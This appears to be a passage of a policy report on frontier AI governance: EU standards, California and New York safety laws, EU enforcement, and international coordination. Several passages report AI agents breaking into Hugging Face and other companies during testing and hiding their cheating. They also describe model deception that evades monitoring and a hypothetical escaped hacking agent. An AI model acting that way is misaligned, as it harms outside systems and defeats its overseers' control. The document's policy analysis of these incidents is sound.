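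These facts weaken but do not refute the claim that big companies dominate the work. A headcount does not measure influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting while an academic comes to one in four. "Independents" is also an unhelpful category, because it may include consultants whose clients are large technology companies, which is what the complainant wanted to find out. The Commission may not hold the minutes, but at least five of its officials can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents.

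The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted much of the reply in her letter of 30 April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it had done to include more groups, but she considered transparency unresolved. She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants.

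The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, she still asked the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), so the complainant was right that outsiders can see too little.

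A modest reform would be to publish each expert's employer and main clients, without recording who said what in meetings. Experts could still speak freely, and outsiders could count how many of them a given company pays. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Parliament and the member states could add a disclosure duty to the proposal.

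### Standards for frontier models

Europe has no harmonised standard for frontier models, and the Commission did not ask JTC 21 to write one. Its request covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

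The European standards reach frontier models indirectly. A company that builds a recruitment tool on top of such a model has to manage its supplier and test the tool, and the JRC expects the standards to work for systems of this kind. But those tests would concern recruitment and would not show whether the underlying model can help someone make a virus. The research behind EN 18286 is also general, drawing on the AI Act, ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 rather than on studies of what models can do.

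A frontier developer can have its management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001. In 2024 the JRC found that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. The joint committee of ISO and IEC has since begun work on documents about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and about judging the quality of systems that generate text. These documents belong to ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI that builds on established methods for testing software.

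In the United States, NIST published a second draft of voluntary guidance in January 2025 on managing the risk that people misuse powerful general-purpose models, with appendices on biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The draft draws on evaluation research and developers' safety practices. It is closer to the concerns of the early summits than anything in the European request, but it is not a technical standard agreed by a standards body.

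NIST has also tried a new way of starting standards, which it calls "zero drafts". Its staff collect suggestions from the public, write a first text and offer it to a standards body, which then follows its normal procedure. One of the first subjects was how to test and evaluate AI. Commenting on a zero draft may be the easiest way for a researcher who cannot attend three years of meetings to influence a standard.

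China has set numerical pass marks for generative AI, but mostly for risks other than weapons and loss of control. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for generative AI services. In sample tests, at least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A national standard on the security of such services took effect in November 2025. Both documents deal mainly with unlawful or discriminatory content, which an inspector can judge by reading the answers. A separate TC260 framework, revised in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control, but it describes risks and countermeasures without specifying a test.

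None of these documents contains an agreed test of how much a frontier model helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work, which is what the invented committee earlier in this account wrote. One obstacle is that even the AI safety institutes have not yet agreed on methods for such experiments. Another is the time it takes to produce a standard. If a test standard took 38 months, as EN 18286 did, and METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, the software tasks that agents can complete would become about 43 times longer between the request for the standard and its adoption. A fixed set of test tasks would be obsolete by the time it was published, whereas a management standard can remain useful because it does not depend on any particular ability.

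Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to a proposal to turn the arguments in safety cases into "hard standards". They argue that such standards are rigid, while a safety case should change with the system and its context. A developer that only has to pass a fixed test may stop looking for dangers that the test leaves out. This is a good reason not to standardise the whole argument for a model's safety, but a weaker reason not to standardise measurements, since a safety case is more convincing if its figures come from a method that other laboratories can repeat.

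A committee could also separate the parts of the standard that will go out of date quickly from the rest. The standard would specify how to recruit novices, grade results and calculate margins of error. A smaller body would keep the list of tasks and replace the easy ones every few months, without a new vote by every country. ISO handles country codes this way, with a maintenance agency that updates the list when a country changes its name. The body for AI tests would have much more power than that agency, because its choice of harder or easier tasks could decide whether a model passes. Its members would need to disclose their employers and clients from the start.

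## Putting commitments and standards into law

A company can ignore even a good test standard until lawmakers give it legal force. They can write the content of a voluntary text into a statute, refer to an outside standard, or accept compliance with a code as evidence that a company has met a broader duty. Suppose a parliament wants developers to measure how much their models help novices with dangerous laboratory work. It could describe the whole test in the law, require a test that follows a named ISO standard, or require adequate testing and let companies show that theirs was adequate by following a code of practice.

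### Copying, referring and accepting

Copying a commitment or standard into a statute suits duties that change slowly. Anyone can read the result for free, and elected legislators have voted on every word. For example, the opening findings of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Legislators therefore turned the practice into a duty. However, numbers in a statute go out of date. SB 53 defines the models it covers by computing power, so by January 2027 and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to change the definitions, and the legislature must pass any change.

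Referring to a standard leaves the technical detail to people who can update it. But a law that names one edition becomes outdated when that edition does, and a law that accepts every future edition lets a committee change people's legal duties without a vote by lawmakers. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by having a public authority approve each document, as the European Commission does when it cites a standard in the Official Journal. Similarly, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules for reporting serious incidents if the federal version is about as strict or stricter. A developer that opts for the federal version and then fails to follow it breaks state law, so nonbinding federal guidance could become binding in California on any company that chose it.

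Accepting adherence to a code as evidence of compliance works best when legislators know what result they want but not the best way to get it. Experts can revise the code without a change in the law, and a company with a better method may use that instead. The approach also creates uncertainty, because a company can follow the code and still lose a case, and the regulator has to judge every alternative method separately. The EU chose this approach for general-purpose models.

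### One duty in four texts

The duty to write and publish a safety framework began as a voluntary commitment in Seoul in May 2024. The EU included it in the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California followed in September 2025 and New York in December. The summits and the Code were linked partly through two of Velasco's co-authors, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who worked on both. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Bengio as chair of one working group behind the chapter and Anderljung as vice-chair of another. The summits' link to the American laws was less direct. California's SB 53 refers to what companies were already doing but does not mention Seoul.

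The table compares the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, with the commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, with SB 53, and with the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes a framework | Companies that signed | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California |
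| Level of detail | A framework "focused on severe risks" | A "state-of-the-art" framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Thresholds | Where risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | Criteria for acceptable risk | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | As in California |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy | Decide whether to proceed, using the criteria | Follow the company's own framework | As in California |
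| Who can read it | The public, with exceptions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary "as necessary" | The public, with explained redactions | As in California |
| Changes | Publish with reasons | Update and notify the AI Office | Publish with a justification within 30 days | As in California |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report "without undue delay" | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
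| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| In force | Frameworks due February 2025 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

#### Who has to write one

The Seoul commitments covered only companies that chose to sign. In the EU, a company may decline to sign the Code but must still comply with the underlying AI Act. California's and New York's laws cover every company above both of their thresholds. Their computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls under neither state's law. Both states count later training toward the total, so a developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 4 × 10²⁵ for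 further training exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

The revenue threshold leaves a gap. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and few customers needs no framework, however capable its model. It must still publish a shorter report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clauses for failing to do so mention only large developers. The first version of New York's law would probably have covered such a start-up fully. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, that version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing power, regardless of the developer's revenue.

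#### What it has to contain

In Seoul, each company decided which risks were severe. The two states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. This definition makes the duty more specific, but neither state sets the capability threshold. A company can still write that a model must not give "meaningful uplift" without defining the phrase, although New York's officials could object that this is not "in detail".

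The EU Code has the most demanding requirements. Signatories must look for risks through a structured process, write scenarios for each risk, test and estimate it, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Their frameworks need only a "high-level description" of these processes, according to a passage METR (2025) quotes. Before releasing a model, the company must prepare a separate, more detailed report on it for the AI Office. The Code exempts a model from its security measures against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little.

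All three later texts are less strict than the Seoul commitments about the decision to release a model. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. Signatories of the Code promise to apply their own criteria when deciding whether to proceed. The California and New York laws require a company only to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. Neither law forbids releasing a model above a threshold unless the company's own framework does.

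#### Breaking one's own framework

Both states can fine a large developer that fails to follow its framework. This is the biggest change since the Seoul summit, when a company that broke its promise risked only its reputation. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A framework that says "we may notify the police" is much harder to violate than one that says "we will notify the police." A developer that promises yearly outside audits also takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. The fines could therefore discourage developers from making specific promises that outsiders can check.

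The rules on changing frameworks help a little. Google DeepMind once removed a numerical threshold from its framework without a clear justification. For a change that important, California's SB 53 would now require the company to publish its reasons within 30 days. But the law does not require the reasons to be good. It was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and the state had no obvious ground for objecting because the company explained its decision.

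California also forbids materially false statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This protection may matter more than the fine, because an outsider would struggle to find out that a company had skipped one of its own tests.

#### Reporting incidents

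The two states set short deadlines for reporting incidents but define an incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

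This definition could miss incidents like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was reported hurt, so only the fourth kind might apply. The agents did hide their cheating, and OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills, not trying to provoke deception. But the company could still conclude in good faith that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased. It would then have no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in. A simpler rule would make any unauthorised access to an outside system reportable, whatever the harm.

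#### New York's two versions

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

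California's legislators had also softened their law, SB 53. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that they dropped earlier proposals for a "kill switch" and compulsory outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom then presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's final text is still stricter than California's in several ways. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners before it operates a frontier model there, and renew it at least every two years. It also pays a share of the regulator's costs and owes $1,000 for each day the filing is missing or false. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can require companies to send in their frameworks and can write detailed rules, so it could tighten the law without another vote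 in the legislature.

The EU's fines are much larger. A company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €600 million, roughly 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. But the American laws make more information public. California requires a company to publish its whole framework apart from redactions, explain those redactions, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

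### How the Code stands in for a standard

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof from the firm to the authority. If a firm's recruitment tool follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, an authority that doubts the tool has to show that it fails to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this benefit as unique to harmonised standards.

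Frontier developers have no such standard to follow, but they can follow the Code instead. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Companies that sign can expect less paperwork and more certainty about what the AI Office wants. But according to the Code's statement of objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If a signatory ran every test in its framework but missed an obvious danger, the AI Office could still find that it had broken the Act.

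The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI also signed, but only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed had earlier counted more than 25 companies. Either total is a poor measure of support for frontier safety, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models.

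Eight of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments are on the Commission's list, and a ninth, xAI, is listed for the safety chapter only. Mistral AI is one of the eight, although it had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues checked. The list includes no Chinese developers. The seven Seoul signatories missing from it are G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

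Meta openly refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. It can leave out any of the Code's measures that it thinks the Act does not require, which partly answers Kaplan's objection. However, officials judging Meta's alternative will probably compare it with the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide.

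### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the article from the Chinese business news service Yicai that lists these powers, also reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

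The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of letters, one about safety and the other about copyright and transparency. A company can be fined for a misleading answer even if its model is safe.

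Ten days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the rules' first enforcement test.

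*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Models still in testing are an obvious difficulty. Signatories of the Code promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but they need not submit a report on the model itself until they are about to put it on the market. The OpenAI agents did their damage during training and testing, so the Act would miss such incidents if it covered only models on the market. A company could then also reduce its legal risk by using its most dangerous models only internally. California avoids part of this problem because the frameworks it requires must also cover internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use.

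By 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four months is not long for a first case that may well end up in court. But both companies signed the Code, and nobody can tell how much protection it gives a signatory until the Commission reaches a decision.

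### When a law has to wait for its standards

A more basic problem with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, was that the supporting standards were late. Legislators set August 2026 as the date for the duties and relied on standards bodies to explain by then how to meet them, but the first harmonised standard, on quality management, did not appear in the Official Journal until October 2026. A company could have complied without standards, but it would have had to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" meant in law and prove that it had met each duty.

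Legislators instead postponed the duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Besides the late standards, many countries might have had nobody ready to enforce the duties on time. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervising the rules.

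The delay spares companies from guessing how to comply, but someone rejected by a biased recruitment tool in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original law would have given. And if companies learn that missing standards postpone their duties, those with experts on the drafting committees have less reason to hurry. Legislators could reduce this incentive to delay by asking the regulator to write temporary specifications that apply whenever a standard is late.

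Lawmakers can also avoid waiting for standards by relying on a code of practice, as the EU did for general-purpose models. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the duties it explains took effect on schedule 23 days later. California went further by making its framework duty independent of any standard. Companies only have to describe how they take standards into account. The law could therefore take effect within about three months of the governor's signature, but it sets no minimum level of safety.

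### Proposals in the US Congress

No federal law in the United States requires a safety framework. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, the penalty for one violation would reach California's maximum for a single violation after four days and New York's maximum for a repeat violation after twelve.

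Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other proposals, none of which is law. Under all three, a regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations, the government could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would survive. They differ in what the evaluations are for:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have test results but no fixed pass mark.
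- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. At METR's latest estimate, the software tasks that agents can complete would become 32 times longer in that time.

These proposals could face the same problem as Europe's high-risk rules, because governments have not yet agreed on how to run many of the most important tests. The problem would be greatest under the MONITOR Act. Without an accepted test, a regulator would have to either delay each new model while it developed a test or approve the model based on the company's own evidence.

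## Coordinating governments that disagree

A government can enforce its AI laws only against companies within its jurisdiction. The EU's AI Office has no power over a foreign developer that sells nothing in Europe, but people in Europe may still suffer if criminals misuse that developer's model or if one of its AI agents breaks into a European company's systems. Governments therefore have reasons to coordinate even when they distrust each other. Coordination can range from using the same terms to letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

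### Six levels of coordination

| Level | What governments agree to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Use the same terms for the same systems and risks | Partial; official texts still define frontier AI and loss of control differently |
| Shared evidence | Start from the same scientific findings | The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report supply findings, but no government has to accept them |
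| Mutual acceptance of tests | Rely on another country's test of a model | The Network has agreed on some methods, but members need not accept each other's results |
| Incident warnings | Tell each other quickly about dangerous events | The US and China have agreed to set up a channel |
| Common limits | Hold developers everywhere to the same maximum risk | No worldwide agreement |
| Inspection | Let outsiders check laboratories and data centres | No worldwide agreement |

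A government gives up more freedom at each level of the table, but rivals can skip levels. The US and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Similarly, the US and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents without accepting each other's tests.

The EU has gone furthest, but only among its 27 members, which share one AI law and one office that enforces it against frontier developers. Developers there still largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on the capabilities of frontier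 models.

### The forums and who is missing

| Forum | Who takes part | Who is missing | Highest level so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Nobody is excluded, but the US opposes the UN's role | Shared evidence |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | China, India and nearly all developing countries | Shared evidence, as companies report it |
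| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Most smaller countries, except through the two unions | Shared vocabulary |
| World Internet Conference | Mainly Chinese companies and institutions, with some foreign experts | American AI developers | Shared evidence |
| The Network | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | China and India | Shared test methods |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Everyone else | Incident warnings, agreed but not yet proven |

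#### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN is the only one of these forums open to every country. According to UN figures in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), 118 countries had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel supplies evidence, and governments meet at the Dialogue to discuss what to do about it.

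The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will next meet in New York in May 2027. The Geneva session ran alongside two other large UN technology meetings, which helps ministries that can afford only one trip. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti said there that AI governance must put people at the centre.

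Nobody has settled how the Dialogue should relate to the summits. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither the Panel nor the Dialogue, although governments adopted it less than five months before the Geneva session. The drafters may have left them out to keep the support of the United States, which voted against the Panel's membership in the month the Declaration was adopted. DFRLab also expected governments to argue over whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mixture, none of which the Dialogue can impose.

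#### The Hiroshima process

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies that take part answer standard questions about topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes their answers.

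A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare than the Seoul commitments did, because each Seoul signatory could organise its safety framework as it liked. But the companies describe their own practices, and if one writes that it tests "extensively" and another "regularly", a reader can't tell which tests more. The G7 could improve the scheme by asking for numbers, such as how many days outside testers had with each model before its release.

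#### Chinese-led forums

The World Internet Conference published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* in 2025, a year before its report on frontier AI. In it, a group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a system of global governance with the UN at its centre. Contributors included Tencent, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations and a computer scientist from the University of Southampton. The group attributes part of the present fragmentation to countries that use export controls and "technological blockades" to gain an advantage. It does not name the United States in that passage, but a footnote cites American work on US chip controls.

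China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025. The proposal is hard to reconcile with China's argument that the UN should be at the centre, unless the new body does something the UN does not, such as supplying computing power or training officials. A government invited to join should ask what members would receive, who would pay, and whether members could outvote the host.

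#### The Network

The institutes in the Network are the closest to accepting each other's tests, and they may have to. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because these tests require security clearance and access to a model's inner workings. The Kenyan or French institute would then have to rely on the American one for these tests on most leading models.

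China's absence from the Network is partly a practical problem. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. To invite China, the Network would have to settle which of them could speak for the country and what they could learn about other members' models. It could start with something less sensitive, such as giving Chinese testers its published tasks and comparing how they grade the same answers.

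### What the governments want

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1–2 September 2026 and agreed on a joint statement and *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States had proposed the principles. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the principles are non-binding and call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators for it. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described "a historic moment of unity".

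At the same meeting, China's delegate, Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua, presented a different programme, calling for multilateralism, open-source AI and a leading role for the UN in setting standards (Yicai, *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行*, 2026). Both countries could still accept the text because its wording is flexible. Under a passage that MeriTalk quotes, governments should use existing sector rules "where appropriate", and each government can decide when that is.

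**The United States** supports voluntary texts and opposes formal global structures. In February 2026 it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and told the UN that the Panel and the Global Dialogue exceeded the UN's mandate. These positions are consistent if the US aim is to keep decisions in Washington, because a president can ignore a voluntary text but cannot control how a UN body develops. Other governments may therefore get further with the US by proposing tasks for existing national agencies. The US position could change, since several bills in Congress would create the kind of AI regulator that the Carolina Principles discourage.

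**China** wants a global framework with broad consensus, and standards that do not discriminate against any country. These goals also serve its interests, because Chinese developers are among the leading publishers of open models and China has more support in the UN than in any group of rich democracies. A bigger role for the UN in standards could shift some work from ISO and IEC, which are outside the UN, to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

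The EU prefers binding rules. Its AI Act's stated aim is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so the EU can influence developers abroad without a treaty. As a G20 member, the EU supported the Carolina Principles, but their phrase "where appropriate" leaves it free to keep its AI Office.

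The UK wants governments to agree on a few principles for keeping humans in control of AI, and it presents itself as a go-between. It has put that agreement ahead of passing its own AI law.

Developing countries mostly ask for access to AI and a say in its rules. The New Delhi text reflects this by emphasizing computing resources, skills and national sovereignty. Fudan University, writing from a Chinese perspective, argues that a country also needs the ability to test models and influence standards, or it will only use what others have built. Fudan also asks how governments would pay for the Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. Developing countries do not form a single bloc, however, and they differed over the UN Panel.

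### The US-China talks

The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written accounts of the agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both the next day but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" each time.

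Officials played down the result. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). President Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's call for human control.

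Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the American timetable had the U.S.-China dialogue meeting by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had started, according to an 11 November article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen later that month. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, and Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, describe the results of those talks.

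| Date in 2026 | In writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Both governments: a dialogue, with the next exchange by November (US) or in November (China), and an agreement to set up an incident channel | Greer: nothing specific on AI. Trump: no change to regulation. Xi: AI must stay under human control |
| By 11 November | No joint text | Bessent: the dialogue has started |
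| November, Shenzhen | China's account: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed. Bessent: humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |

Bessent's point about military decisions would be the most important of these, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks. In 2024, both governments did record a narrower promise by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Until both governments publish the broader version, it is best treated as an American official's account. They could do so in December, when the two countries' current presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

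#### What an incident channel would need

The agreement on the channel also leaves out most of what would make it work. Suppose a hacking agent escapes while an American developer is testing it and enters the computers of a Chinese port. Engineers at the port see an attack from an American address and suspect the US government. Six hours later, the developer notices and tells the US government. An American official could then call a counterpart in Beijing, explain that no government ordered the attack, send the addresses the agent used and confirm that the company has stopped it.

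For this to work at any hour, both governments have to name a duty officer and agree on which events require a call and how soon. They also have to decide whether the other side may publish what it learns or use it in court, since companies will otherwise hesitate to tell their own government. The official in Beijing needs some reason to believe the caller, because a government that had ordered the attack could give the same account. Logs from the developer's test would help, particularly if the two sides had agreed on a format beforehand. The governments could find many of the gaps by running a drill with an invented incident.

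China and the US agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two channels should have separate contacts but a quick way to transfer calls between them, because it may be unclear in the first hour whether an intrusion is an accident or an attack.

### The Manchester Compact

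Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use it to broker a global AI agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, cites Politico for this). He gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains, he wants a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

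1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". None of the four guardrails limits this, although the first could if governments defined when a person must approve a research step. The second corresponds to incident warnings, and the third could correspond to inspection, depending on what the "independent experts" are allowed to see. The fourth is so broad that almost any government could claim to comply already.

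Incident reporting is probably the easiest of the four to turn into a commitment that outsiders can check. For example, each G20 government could promise to name an office by 1 July 2027 to receive foreign warnings about AI incidents, and to publish the number of warnings received each year. Governments could do this without agreeing on any limits for AI, and they would know which offices to contact first if an incident spread to several countries at once.

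The British AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The standards will be only one institute's proposals unless a standards body adopts them, but ISO and IEC could use them as a first draft.

Britain will find it harder to persuade other governments to accept independent checks because it cannot yet require them at home, where its institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. The government has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An agreement would spare British companies from rules that companies elsewhere don't have to follow.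 But if the talks fail, Britain will have lost a year. Passing a law first would also give other governments a working example.

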